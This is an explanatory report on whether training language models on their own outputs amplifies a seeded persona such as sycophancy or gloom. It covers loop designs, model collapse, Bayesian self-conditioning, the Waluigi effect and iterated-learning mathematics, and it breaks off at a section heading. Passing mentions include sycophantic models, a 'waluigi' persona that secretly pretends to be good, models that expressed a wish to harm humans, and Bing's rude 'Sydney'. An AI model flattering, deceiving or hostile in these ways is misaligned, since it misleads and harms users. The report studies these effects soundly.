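# Does repeated self-training amplify the persona that generated the data?

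## Self-training loops, personas and what can happen to a trait

Self-training means training a language model on text that it or an earlier version of it produced. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. It generates text by repeatedly sampling from those probabilities, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers in the network that determine the probabilities. Developers train on model-written text because it is cheap to produce in bulk and easy to shape to a purpose. But the text carries the manner of the model that wrote it as well as the content. If that model flatters its users, the next model learns from flattering examples, and may then write the training data for the model after it.

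Over many rounds, the flattery might grow, stay level, fade, or change with no steady direction. If it grows, the loop could be strengthening the persona that wrote the data, habits the model already had before the loop began, or whatever a filter or judge favoured when it picked outputs for training.

### One generation of a loop

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, ran loops of this kind for seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness and a superstitious optimism that they call "lucky". They first gave an ordinary model a character by fine-tuning it (training it further) on a small set of model-written examples in that character. The resulting model is the seed model, and its character is the seed persona. Each generation after that is one round of sampling outputs and training on them.

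The experimenter first needs prompts. Roe and colleagues mostly used open-ended requests for advice about work, health and practical decisions. They noticed that a trait is more likely to grow with such prompts, because they leave room for many characters to show. A request to sort a list of numbers, by contrast, gives a hopeless character little chance to express itself. The current model then answers the prompts, choosing each token with some randomness, so two runs from the same model yield different data.

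Some loops then include a selection step, which makes some outputs count for more than others. In some of the runs in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) generated three times as much text as they needed and kept a third of it based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Other loops keep only the programs that pass their unit tests. Without selection, every output goes into the training set. The experimenter trains the next model on that set, tests it on a separate list of questions, and then has it answer the prompts to start the next round.

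It matters a good deal which weights the training starts from. Write M₀ for the seed model, D₁ for a sample of its outputs, and D₂ for a sample of the outputs of the next model, M₁. In a *restarted loop* every generation trains the same initial model afresh:

M₁ = Train(M_initial, D₁), M₂ = Train(M_initial, D₂), and so on.

In a *restarted loop*, only data passes forward. Anything M₁ learned that does not show in D₂ is lost, and each generation starts again with the initial model's habits. In a *continued loop*, the weights pass forward too, so M₂ = Train(M₁, D₂), and small changes can accumulate. Roe and colleagues restarted most of the loops in which a model imitated its predecessor, and ran their preference-based loops in both forms. Nakamura and colleagues ran a continued loop. A result from one design may not hold for the other.

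### Four ways of training on the outputs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. Each example consists of a prompt and a response, and training raises the probability of every response token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The method does not mark any response as worse than another.

Training on documents applies the same objective to text with no user or assistant in it. Roe and colleagues had their models write whole documents from opening lines such as "Teenager wins national science competition", then trained the next generation on those documents. Nakamura and colleagues stayed closer to pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, and used a billion tokens of self-generated text per generation. Such experiments imitate, at a tiny scale, how model-written text on the web reaches later models.

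Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one "chosen" and one "rejected". It scores each response by the logarithm of its probability under the model in training minus the logarithm of its probability under a fixed reference model. Training pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's, and a coefficient called β sets how strongly the method holds the model near the reference. The model therefore learns what to move away from as well as what to move towards. A DPO loop always involves selection, because someone or something has to decide which response is chosen. In the loops of Roe and colleagues, the latest model's response was chosen and, in the standard version, the initial model's response was rejected.

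In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the model attempts a task, a check such as a unit test or an answer key grades the attempts, and an update makes the successful ones more probable. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used in model development, splits this process into a generator that produces attempts and a trainer that computes updates from them. The process is a self-training loop with very short generations, and it is a continued loop because each update starts from the weights left by the last one.

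### Personas and trait scores

There is no settled definition of a persona. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, noting that researchers use the word interchangeably with trait, role and character. They treat a persona as a behavioural disposition, specified by a written description and a scoring rubric. Here the word has a broader meaning, a cluster of traits, values and manner of speech that a model's outputs express together. Sycophancy would be one trait in such a cluster.

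*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for why a persona's traits might be linked. Marks and colleagues argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, because predicting what people write requires some model of the writer. Later training elicits and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is distinct from the network that produces it, much as a fictional character is distinct from the novelist. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give this response to this prompt, and training moves the Assistant towards that sort. Marks and colleagues use the idea to explain why models that learned to write insecure code have also expressed a wish to harm humans. If they are right, a self-training loop can pass on more than the one trait an experimenter measures, though they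 are unsure how complete the account is.

To track a trait through a self-training loop, researchers score it numerically, usually with a second language model as judge. Roe and colleagues asked each model 12 questions per trait and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate every response from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. Each score is an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. For example, if the judge assigns probability 0.4 to a rating of 75, 0.3 to 80 and 0.2 to 70, the score is about 75.6. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use a similar scale from 0 to 100, and they checked their judge against human ratings and a second judge model.

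A trait score is only a proxy for the trait. Twelve questions cover a small part of what a character might do, as Roe and colleagues acknowledge. A model could flatter people about their essays but be blunt about their investments, and a list of questions about essays would miss the bluntness. The judge can also give high scores to surface signs of a trait. One "lucky" loop ended in responses that were mostly repeated emojis, and these scored near the maximum for luckiness, though it is hard to see a richer character in them. A 60 for gloom is also not equivalent to a 60 for flattery, since each trait has its own questions and rubric. The scores can support comparisons of one trait across generations, provided the judge and questions stay the same.

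*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as the difference between two averages of a model's internal activations. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took one average while the model wrote in a given character and the other while it wrote in the opposite one. They could extract such vectors after only 0.22 per cent of the pre-training of Olmo 3, an open model family, and use them to steer the finished chat model. So the model that starts a self-training loop probably already has representations that could develop into many characters no experimenter seeded.

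### What can happen to the score

Suppose an initial model scores 20 on some trait and seeding raises the score to 40. The numbers in this table are invented, and generation 0 is the seed model.

| Outcome | Scores in generations 0 to 4 | Defining feature |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | 40, 48, 57, 65, 72, with similar figures in repeat runs | The trait rises above its starting level, in the direction of the generating persona, on average over repeated runs |
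| Maintenance | 40, 41, 39, 40, 41 | The trait stays roughly level |
| Decay | 40, 34, 28, 24, 21 | The trait weakens |
| Drift | Run A: 40, 45, 50, 49, 56<br>Run B: 40, 36, 33, 34, 26<br>Run C: 40, 42, 37, 40, 38 | Sampling and training noise move the score in no particular direction, and the changes average out to about zero |
| Reversion to the prior | High seed: 40, 34, 28, 24, 21<br>Low seed: 4, 9, 14, 17, 19 | The score moves towards what the initial model favours, whichever persona started the loop |

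Drift is the outcome most easily mistaken for another. Run A alone looks like amplification and run B alone looks like decay, but the three runs average 40 or 41 in every generation. Roe and colleagues count a run as amplifying if it scores at least 15 points above the seed model in the fourth generation or later, so run A would qualify. Their threshold is a sensible way to flag runs for a closer look, but it applies to one run at a time, so the definition in the table requires a rise on average over repeated runs.

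As the table shows, decay and reversion to the prior can produce identical series. "Decay" describes only a fall, while "reversion to the prior" means that the loop is heading towards what the learner favours before it sees the current data. A second loop that starts on the other side of the initial model tests whether this is happening. The low-seed loop rises from 4 to 19, but this is not amplification because the loop is moving away from its own seed persona.

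Reversion is one case of movement towards an attractor, a state that a loop approaches from a range of starting points. An attractor can differ from the initial model's level. If the selection step favours warm answers, loops that start at 4 and at 40 on a scale of warmth might both end near 80. The loop that started at 40 would then meet the definition of amplification, even though its endpoint depended mostly on the selection rule and little on the seed persona.

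### Model collapse

Much of the research on self-training concerns a different problem, model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* for a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that little resembles the original and often has much less variety.

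Finite sampling is the main cause they identify. If a phrase occurs in one response out of a thousand, a sample of 500 responses has a 61 per cent chance of missing it. If the sample misses it, a model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its data would never use the phrase again.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of them conflicting. They also objected that many of the alarming results come from loops that discard all earlier data at every generation, which developers have no reason to do. In the plainer wording of *Context Collapse* (2026), a model's output quality degrades when developers train it repeatedly on data from its previous versions instead of on fresh real data. In this report, model collapse means a loss of quality and diversity under such training.

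The term "collapse" does not refer to any particular character. If every response shrank to the same mildly cheerful paragraph, the loop would have collapsed even though its cheerfulness score stayed the same. A trait could also grow stronger while the prose remained varied and competent. Schaeffer and colleagues draw a similar distinction using a simple case from Shumailov's work, in which each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the last. The curve's spread shrinks to nothing while its centre wanders at random. If the horizontal axis measured a trait, the shrinking would be collapse and the wandering would be drift. Nakamura and colleagues tracked perplexity and benchmark scores, which can be used to detect collapse but not to determine whether the model became gloomier.

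### Where such loops occur

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is unusually well documented. Its post-training (the phase that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant) consists of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning with a verifier, and models write much of the data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the SFT set for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version contains about 2.3 million synthetic reasoning traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The developers' own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), says the DPO stage pairs chosen responses from Qwen3 32B with rejected ones from a weaker model. For the chat version, GPT-4.1 judged a further 125,000 pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Most of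 this is not self-training, because the teachers and the judge belong to other model families. Olmo may pick up their manner without passing its own back to them. It learns from its own attempts only in the last stage, reinforcement learning.

Anthropic describes a process closer to a closed loop. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models, which sets out the character the company wants them to have. Claude uses the constitution to write synthetic conversations and responses and to rank possible responses, so the same persona helps both write and select the data. Anthropic says the conversations, responses and rankings can all be used to train future versions of Claude.

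The web is a looser and much larger channel for model output to return to training data. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for the errors of AI-text detectors. They estimate that about 24 per cent of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, put the share among newly published sites at about 35 per cent by mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. They also found that the spread of AI text had made the web's tone more positive. A developer who trains a new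 model from scratch on such a crawl runs something like a restarted loop, in which most pages are still free of AI text and the rest contain the output of many models.

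## The argument from self-conditioning within one text

The main reason to expect repeated self-training to amplify a persona is that a model's earlier words influence its later ones within a single text, without any further training. A gloomy opening makes a gloomy second paragraph more likely, and two gloomy paragraphs make a cheerful third unlikely. If training on a model's own outputs works in a similar way, the persona that generated the first batch of data should grow stronger with each generation.

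In steps, the argument runs:

1. From the text so far, a model infers what sort of character is speaking.
2. It favours next words that fit that character.
3. Those words join the text and count as further evidence for the same character.
4. Training a model on its outputs repeats this process in the weights, with the training data in place of the earlier text.
5. Over many generations the loop therefore converges on one persona, the one that was ahead at the start.

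The idea that a model infers a character and then continues it owes much to the essay *Simulators* (2022) by janus, a pseudonymous writer on AI alignment. Janus observed that GPT models do not generally seem to pursue goals, but that a suitable prompt can make them behave as if they did. The essay therefore distinguishes the model, which it calls a simulator, from the "simulacra" it produces, only some of which are agents.

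Cleo Nardo gave this a more mathematical form in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. On this account a model starts with a prior over all the processes that could have produced a text, and reweights them in a roughly Bayesian way as the text grows:

weight of a character after some text ∝ prior weight × probability that this character would write that text

The next-word prediction blends what all the characters would write, in proportion to each character's weight. Nardo also conjectured that some characters are attractors, which a conversation will eventually enter and not leave.

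The closest thing to a defence of the step from text to training is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, on which every training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates how a mild leaning might become extreme. It traces Claude's slide into mystical talk, or "spiritual bliss", in long conversations to a persona that training had made "kind of a hippie".

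### A calculation with two characters

Suppose a model is continuing a text whose author is either gloomy or cheerful, with equal probability. Each sentence opens with "sadly" or "happily". The gloomy author picks "sadly" with probability 0.8, and the cheerful one with probability 0.2. Here, the model's belief is the probability it assigns to the author being gloomy.

The model blends the two authors, so it writes "sadly" first with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If it writes "sadly", the probability it assigns to the author who favors that word rises to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If it writes "happily", that probability falls to 0.2. The two words are equally likely, so the average probability after the model samples one word is still 0.5.

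The second word depends on the first. After one "sadly", the probability of another is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the model is more likely to continue the way it started.

| First two words | Probability | Belief in the gloomy author |
|---|---|---|
| Sadly, sadly | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| One of each, in either order | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Happily, happily | 0.34 | 0.06 |

The average is again 0.5. By the tenth word, the belief is above 0.996 or below 0.004 in 88 per cent of texts, and by the twentieth, in 99 per cent. The feedback is therefore strong enough to settle nearly every text firmly into one character, but half become gloomy and half cheerful.

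None of this depends on the even start. If the belief begins at 0.6, it moves to 0.86 after "sadly" (probability 0.56) and to 0.27 after "happily" (probability 0.44), and the average is 0.6. About 60 per cent of texts will eventually lock into the gloomy author. In general, for a character c and possible next words w:

average new belief = Σ P(w) × [P(c) × P(w | c) / P(w)] = P(c) × Σ P(w | c) = P(c)

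The P(w) outside the bracket is how often the model writes the word, and the P(w) inside is the probability it predicted for the word. When the two are equal they cancel, leaving the model's initial belief. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is a *martingale*. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a theorem of Doob's to show that predictions with this property converge to a random limit. Exact self-conditioning therefore makes each text settle on one character, as long as the words keep providing evidence about which character is writing, but it doesn't raise any character's probability on average.

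As a model conditions on its own earlier words, a mild leaning towards gloom becomes strong in some texts and disappears in others, in exactly the proportions of the original leaning. This rules out the version of the argument in which self-conditioning alone makes the leaning stronger overall.

Even if lock-in did favour one side, its effect would also be limited. A model that starts at 60 per cent gloomy writes "sadly" 56 per cent of the time overall. If every text locked into the gloomy author, the figure would rise only to 80 per cent, the gloomy author's own rate. Inference can only change the mix of characters the model already represents, so it cannot produce one gloomier than all of them.

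### The claim that a revealed character cannot be left

Nardo's post takes its name from Waluigi, the rival of Luigi in Nintendo's games. In its example, a prompt establishes that a chatbot hates croissants. Two characters fit the prompt, a "luigi" who does hate them and a "waluigi" who secretly loves them but pretends to hate them. The waluigi may declare a love of croissants at any moment, and this would permanently rule out the luigi, who would never say so. But no behaviour can rule out the waluigi, because a waluigi can imitate anything a luigi does. Nardo concluded that waluigis are attractors and that a long enough conversation will collapse into a waluigi.

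Readers pointed out the flaw in the comments, using an example much like the calculation above. In it, the luigi always outputs A, the waluigi outputs A or B with equal probability, and the two start at even odds. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the luigi, so the chance that the next output is a B falls from 1/4 to 1/6, then 1/10, then 1/18. Nardo's argument needs the chance of collapse to stay roughly constant, but here it shrinks so quickly that only half of all conversations ever contain a B, which matches the waluigi's starting probability. The process looks lopsided because one B identifies the waluigi with certainty while As favour the luigi only gradually, but the probability of each character, averaged over all conversations, stays the same.

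The visible output can still change. If the waluigi sticks to B after its first B, then B is the first output in 25 per cent of conversations and the hundredth output in almost 50 per cent. A trait score taken at successive points in a conversation would rise steadily because the waluigi would have had more chances to produce its first B, even though it would not have gained any weight.

The best defence of the original claim is that models have limited memory. If only the last ten outputs fit in the context window (the stretch of text a model can take into account), there can never be more evidence for the luigi than ten As. The weight on the waluigi then never falls below 1/1025, the chance of a B never falls below 1/2050, and a B is certain to come eventually. That seems right, but the average wait roughly doubles with each extra output the window can hold, from about 2,000 outputs with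 a window of ten to about 2 million with a window of twenty. For a waluigi that rarely produces a B, the evidence builds up more slowly and a short window matters more, but modern context windows are very long. Nardo eventually accepted that the transitions are not inevitable, and pointed out that a model can also get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word forever.

The claim that the luigi can never return also depends on the luigi's probability of a B being exactly zero. If it is 1 per cent, a single B makes the waluigi 50 times as likely as the luigi, but six As in a row then put the luigi ahead again. Fiction does have good characters who pretend to be bad, though commenters thought them rarer than bad characters who pretend to be good. The post cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, "Sydney", as evidence of permanence. In early 2023 it turned rude in several published conversations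 and was not seen to turn polite again. People published those conversations because they were strange, so they are a poor guide to how often a chatbot recovers.

### What breaks the balance

The cancellation fails whenever a model samples words at different rates from those used in its inference. The most common cause is *temperature*, a sampling setting that raises every word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Setting T to 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while lower values make likely words even more likely.

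Sampling at T = 0.5 from the model that starts at 60 per cent gloomy raises the probability that it opens with "sadly" from 0.56 to 0.62. The average probability it assigns to the gloomy author after one word rises from 0.60 to 0.63. By the end, about 65 per cent of texts settle on the gloomy author, compared with 60 per cent under exact sampling. At a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely word, all texts settle on the gloomy author.

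Low temperature has a larger effect on how each author writes. In a text that has settled on the gloomy author, "sadly" opens 94 per cent of sentences, although that author's own rate is 80 per cent. Sampling can therefore exaggerate either author beyond their own rate, which inference alone cannot do. Which author gains overall depends on which was more likely to begin with. With even odds, half the texts become extremely gloomy and half extremely cheerful, and the average does not change.

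Overconfidence can strengthen or weaken the character that was ahead, depending on what the model is overconfident about. A model could be too sure of its starting point and write as though its 60 per cent leaning were 69 per cent. This has much the same effect as a low temperature, and a correct reader's average belief after one word would rise to 0.63. A model could also read too much into each new word. If it treats each word as though it had seen it twice, its belief jumps to 0.96 after "sadly" and drops to 0.09 after "happily", and the average falls from 0.60 to about 0.58. The average falls because the first word or two have more influence and the original leaning counts for less.

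*Martingale Score* (2025) offers a way to distinguish these cases. An exact Bayesian's current belief does not predict how that belief will change next, so a regression of changes in belief on prior beliefs should have a slope of zero. A positive slope means that strong beliefs tend to get stronger, which must happen for the amplification argument to hold. The overreaction described above would give a negative slope.

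Training can also sharpen a model's output distribution, so that it behaves at T = 1 as an earlier version did at a lower temperature. There is some evidence that this makes a model's predictions drift as it conditions on its own output. Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on very simple data, such as tosses of a biased coin. They put 50 tosses in the prompt, had the model generate 25 or 100 more, and checked whether its predictions had shifted on average. The predictions should not shift, because the generated tosses give the model no new information about the coin. Over 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range of an exact Bayesian reference, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100, departures were more frequent. The largest GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4, and Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction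 tuning (training to follow users' requests) may be the reason.

Departures also appeared with short descriptions of patients' symptoms and, for every model except GPT-3.5, with numbers drawn from a bell curve. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few tosses. Falck and colleagues call the effect "introspective hallucinations" because the model's predictions change in response to its own output. They add that accumulated error could explain some of the effect. A model with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step has a 22 per cent chance of making at least one error within 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance within 100.

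These results show that the balance can break. They are much weaker evidence that it breaks in favour of the character that was ahead, since a shift in either direction fails the test. The models are also old, and coin tosses involve no persona. The tests used coins because the order of tosses carries no information. Order does matter in ordinary prose, so a model that wrote sadder endings than openings might only be reproducing how stories usually develop.

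Later work suggests that self-conditioning may have a limited effect. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that present models do not make exact Bayesian predictions, since reordering the examples in a prompt can change the next word, but argues that their total prediction error can stay close to a Bayesian's. *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) examined networks that learn to make Bayesian predictions from simulated datasets. When these networks conditioned on their own samples, their predictions narrowed slightly over the first few steps and then held steady. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that conditioning on their own samples can also stabilise language models' beliefs, after which their confidence matches their accuracy better on question-answering benchmarks. If self-conditioning usually behaves this way, it shifts a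 model's predictions slightly at first but does not keep amplifying the shift.

### From the context to the weights

Even a strong bias within each text would not show that self-training amplifies a persona, because a training set contains thousands of texts whose biases can balance out. Suppose the model with even odds writes 10,000 texts, of which about 5,000 lock into the gloomy author and 5,000 into the cheerful one. A new model that fits this data well will learn that the two kinds of text are equally common and will begin its own next text at even odds, so the mixture will not change. A cruder model that blurred the two authors together would lose the lock-in, but it would still write "sadly" half the time.

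The same point holds for the training updates themselves. Imitation training raises the log-probability of each example, and the direction of that push is the gradient, written ∇. When the examples come from the model's own distribution P, the average push at the start of training is

Σ P(text) × ∇ log P(text) = Σ ∇P(text) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all possible texts always add up to 1. Any one text pulls the weights towards itself, but over everything the model might have written the pulls cancel. A finite sample leaves some noise, which can move the model either way. This result covers continued loops with unselected outputs sampled at T = 1. In a restarted loop the initial model did not write the data, so training does push it in a definite direction, towards the seed persona. But the best fit to the data is still a copy of the seed model's distribution, and training that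 stops early will fall short of it.

Evidence that a predictor behaves like a Bayesian within one text does not show that training changes its weights in the same way. If training did work that way, a learner might be able to do better than copy its data. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) reviews work showing that an ideal predictor, trained on text from a mixture of simple statistical processes, will infer from a prompt which process it is reading. The paper notes that this does not imply that gradient training performs Bayesian updating over the weights. A second pass over the same examples changes the weights again, though it contains no new evidence, and the size of each step depends on a chosen learning rate. A new conversation also starts with an empty context, whereas nothing resets the weights in a continued training loop. Mathematical models of chains of learners make these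 differences precise, and in some of them the chain converges, though not always on the persona that started it.

The step is valid under some conditions, the simplest of which is low temperature. Suppose each generation samples at T = 0.5 and the next learns the resulting distribution perfectly. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so in a text written in the gloomy character, the odds for "sadly" rise from 4:1 (80 per cent) to 16:1 (94 per cent) and then to 256:1 (99.6 per cent). Training makes the effect of the sampling setting a property of the model, and the next generation sharpens it again. But the procedure amplifies only what was already most probable, so a seed persona that shows in 30 per cent of choices falls to 16 per cent after one generation.

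Selection has a similar effect without changing the temperature. If a judge keeps 60 per cent of gloomy texts and 40 per cent of cheerful ones, an even mixture becomes 60 per cent gloomy in the first generation, 69 per cent in the second and 77 per cent in the third. This change comes from the judge's preference rather than the seed persona.

Pooling also fails if the texts are not independent. An experimenter who trains on one very long conversation, or who puts earlier outputs into the prompts for later ones, may get a training set that expresses only one character. The next model would then take on that character in full. But the character would have emerged by chance, so this would be drift, even if the change in a single run looked dramatic.

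The remaining route is generalisation from one kind of prompt to another. A seed model might be gloomy about money and fairly cheerful about everything else. If a restarted loop trains the initial model only on the answers about money, the new model may learn that the Assistant is a gloomy character and be gloomier about holidays than the seed model was. The persona selection model predicts this spread, which would raise the trait score on a broad list of questions even if the answers about money were no gloomier than before. But it could not strengthen a character that never appears in the training data. One commenter made a similar objection to Nardo's claim that training on human feedback strengthens hidden waluigis, arguing that a character that never affects the outputs during training receives no reinforcement, however well its answers would have scored.

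## What mathematical models of chains of learners predict

Cognitive scientists have long studied *iterated learning*, a process that resembles a self-training loop. A learner sees some data, infers a hypothesis about what produced them, and uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner. Researchers developed the idea to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. In their models the hypothesis is usually a language and the data are utterances, but the mathematics is the same if the hypothesis is a persona and the data are its statements.

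Every learner in the standard model has the same prior, so the chain corresponds to a restarted loop.

### Learners who sample

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyzed chains of learners that use Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the data. This gives a *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis after seeing the data. In the first version of the model, each learner picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner picks a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability, regardless of the starting data or how much data each learner sees.

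The theorem applies only if all learners share one prior and one way of producing data, and know how probable each hypothesis makes the data. The chain must also be able to get from any hypothesis to any other without falling into a fixed cycle. For example, if two personas never produced the same statements, whichever came first would last forever.

The core of the proof is short. Suppose the last learner's hypothesis follows the prior P(h), so that the data d occur with the probability P(d) that the prior implies. The next learner then adopts hypothesis h with probability

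Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = P(h)

so the prior reproduces itself. This is the same cancellation that keeps a self-conditioning model's belief level on average. A chain that starts elsewhere moves towards the prior because each learner applies the prior afresh, while the influence of the starting data weakens with every step.

In an example with two personas, A has a prior of 0.3 and produces a marked statement, such as a gloomy one, with probability 0.8. B has a prior of 0.7 and produces a marked statement with probability 0.2. Each learner sees two statements from its predecessor.

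| Marked statements out of two | Probability if A wrote them | Probability if B wrote them | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.873 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.300 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.026 |

A sampling learner adopts A with these probabilities:

after A: 0.64 × 0.873 + 0.32 × 0.300 + 0.04 × 0.026 = 0.656

after B: 0.04 × 0.873 + 0.32 × 0.300 + 0.64 × 0.026 = 0.148

The chain therefore leaves A with probability 0.344 and returns to it with probability 0.148. In the long run departures balance arrivals, so the probability of A settles at 0.148 / (0.148 + 0.344) = 0.30, which is its prior probability.

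### Learners who maximize

Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, considered learners who always pick the hypothesis with the highest posterior. In the example, such a learner picks A only after two marked statements. The chain leaves A with probability 0.36 and returns with probability 0.04, so A's long-run share is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.36) = 0.10. B's share is therefore 90 per cent, though the learners' preference for it was 70 per cent.

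The next table gives the probability that a learner holds A, for chains that start from each persona.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samplers, start with A | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Samplers, start with B | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Maximizers, start with A | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
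| Maximizers, start with B | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A maximizer's result depends little on the exact strength of the prior. Two marked statements make A the favourite if A's prior is above 1/17, or about 0.06, and one statement of each kind leaves B ahead if A's prior is below 0.5. Every prior between those limits gives A a probability of exactly 0.10. Maximizing therefore exaggerates a weak preference for B, moving A from a prior of 0.45 down to 0.10, but it can also soften a strong one, moving A slightly up from 0.07 to 0.10.

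Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, reports the same pattern in the 2007 model: the amount of data affected the outcome, but the strength of the learners' preference for regular languages did not. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, an earlier conference paper, give figures for a small case. Their languages assign each of four meanings to one of four classes, such as verb endings, and a fully regular language puts all four meanings in one class. The prior made a fully regular language only 1.7 times as probable as a fully irregular one, and the four fully regular languages together had 2.3 per cent of the prior probability. In the long run, learners had one of these four languages 58 per cent of the time when they saw ten examples each, 70 per cent with six and 84 per cent with three.

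But the exaggeration depends on ambiguous data. In the two-persona example, B's advantage comes entirely from the case with one statement of each kind, where the evidence is neutral and the learner picks B because it has the higher prior. If each learner sees only one statement, that case cannot arise. The learner picks A after a marked statement and B after an unmarked one, the chain switches from either persona to the other with probability 0.2, and A ends at 0.50, well above its prior. Three statements also give 0.50. Griffiths and Kalish's formula for two languages also gives an even split when the languages never agree and production errors are rare enough.

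No theorem for maximizers is as clean as the one for samplers. Griffiths and Kalish could say only that the chain should centre roughly on the hypothesis with the highest prior, with some spread around it. They reported that no explicit results existed for discrete sets of hypotheses.

### A stronger claim about convergence

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies iterated learning to language models and makes a stronger claim. According to its Proposition 1, if Bayesian learners share a prior and pick the most probable hypothesis, then after enough generations every learner will put all its probability on a single hypothesis. That hypothesis is a stationary point of the prior, such as a local maximum, though elsewhere the paper describes it simply as the hypothesis with the highest prior. In the example, B would end at 1.00 and A at zero.

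Their proof draws an analogy with *expectation-maximization* (EM), a method for fitting a statistical model when some of the data are hidden. To sort unlabelled points into clusters, for instance, EM estimates how likely each point is to belong to each cluster, moves the clusters to fit those estimates, and repeats. No round makes the fit worse. In the analogy, the hypothesis corresponds to the cluster positions, and the data passed between learners correspond to the hidden labels. Nothing corresponds to the observed points, so the procedure can only move toward hypotheses with higher prior probability.

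Griffiths and Kalish had already compared chains of learners to *stochastic* EM, which uses one random draw of the hidden labels instead of an average over all the possibilities. Because of these random draws, they expected a spread around the favoured hypothesis. Ren and colleagues remove that spread by replacing the average over the data a learner actually sees with the average over everything its predecessor might have written. They assume that each learner sees enough data for the two averages to agree. This removes the 4 per cent chance that B writes two marked statements, leading its successor to adopt A.

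That step also removes the chance of leaving A. Without sampling noise, a learner switches from the old hypothesis to a new one only if

[log P(new) − log P(old)] / m > D

where m is the number of statements and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here D measures how strongly an average statement by the old persona counts against the new one. For a switch from A to B, D is 0.83 and the left-hand side is 0.85 / m. With one statement the prior just wins, and the chain moves to B permanently. With two, the left-hand side falls to 0.42, and a chain that starts with A stays with A for ever. So the assumption does turn the example's 0.10 into full convergence, but on whichever persona came first. Griffiths and Kalish mention the general problem: with discrete hypotheses, EM can settle on one that is not the best.

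Proposition 1 is more convincing for a trait that varies by degrees. Learners with gloom scores of 39.9, 40 and 40.1 produce almost the same statements, so even a small difference in the prior between these scores can decide which one the next learner adopts. The chain can then move towards a peak of the prior in small steps. These steps shrink as m grows, and Ren and colleagues note that too much data per generation slows convergence.

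The amount of data matters just as much for distinct personas. With sampling noise added back, a chain of maximizers that starts with A keeps it for an average of about 3 generations if each learner sees two statements, about 30 if each sees ten, and about 385 if each sees twenty. A loop that trains on many thousands of outputs for a few generations could therefore copy a distinctive persona faithfully, even if the theory predicts that the persona will become rare in the long run.

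Ren and colleagues also add an *interaction phase*, in which each learner carries out a task and discards the hypotheses that fail it. In the proof, every failed hypothesis gets a prior of zero, so the chain should converge on the remaining hypothesis with the highest prior. A task that ruled out B would leave only A, however low A's prior.

### Ren and colleagues' experiments

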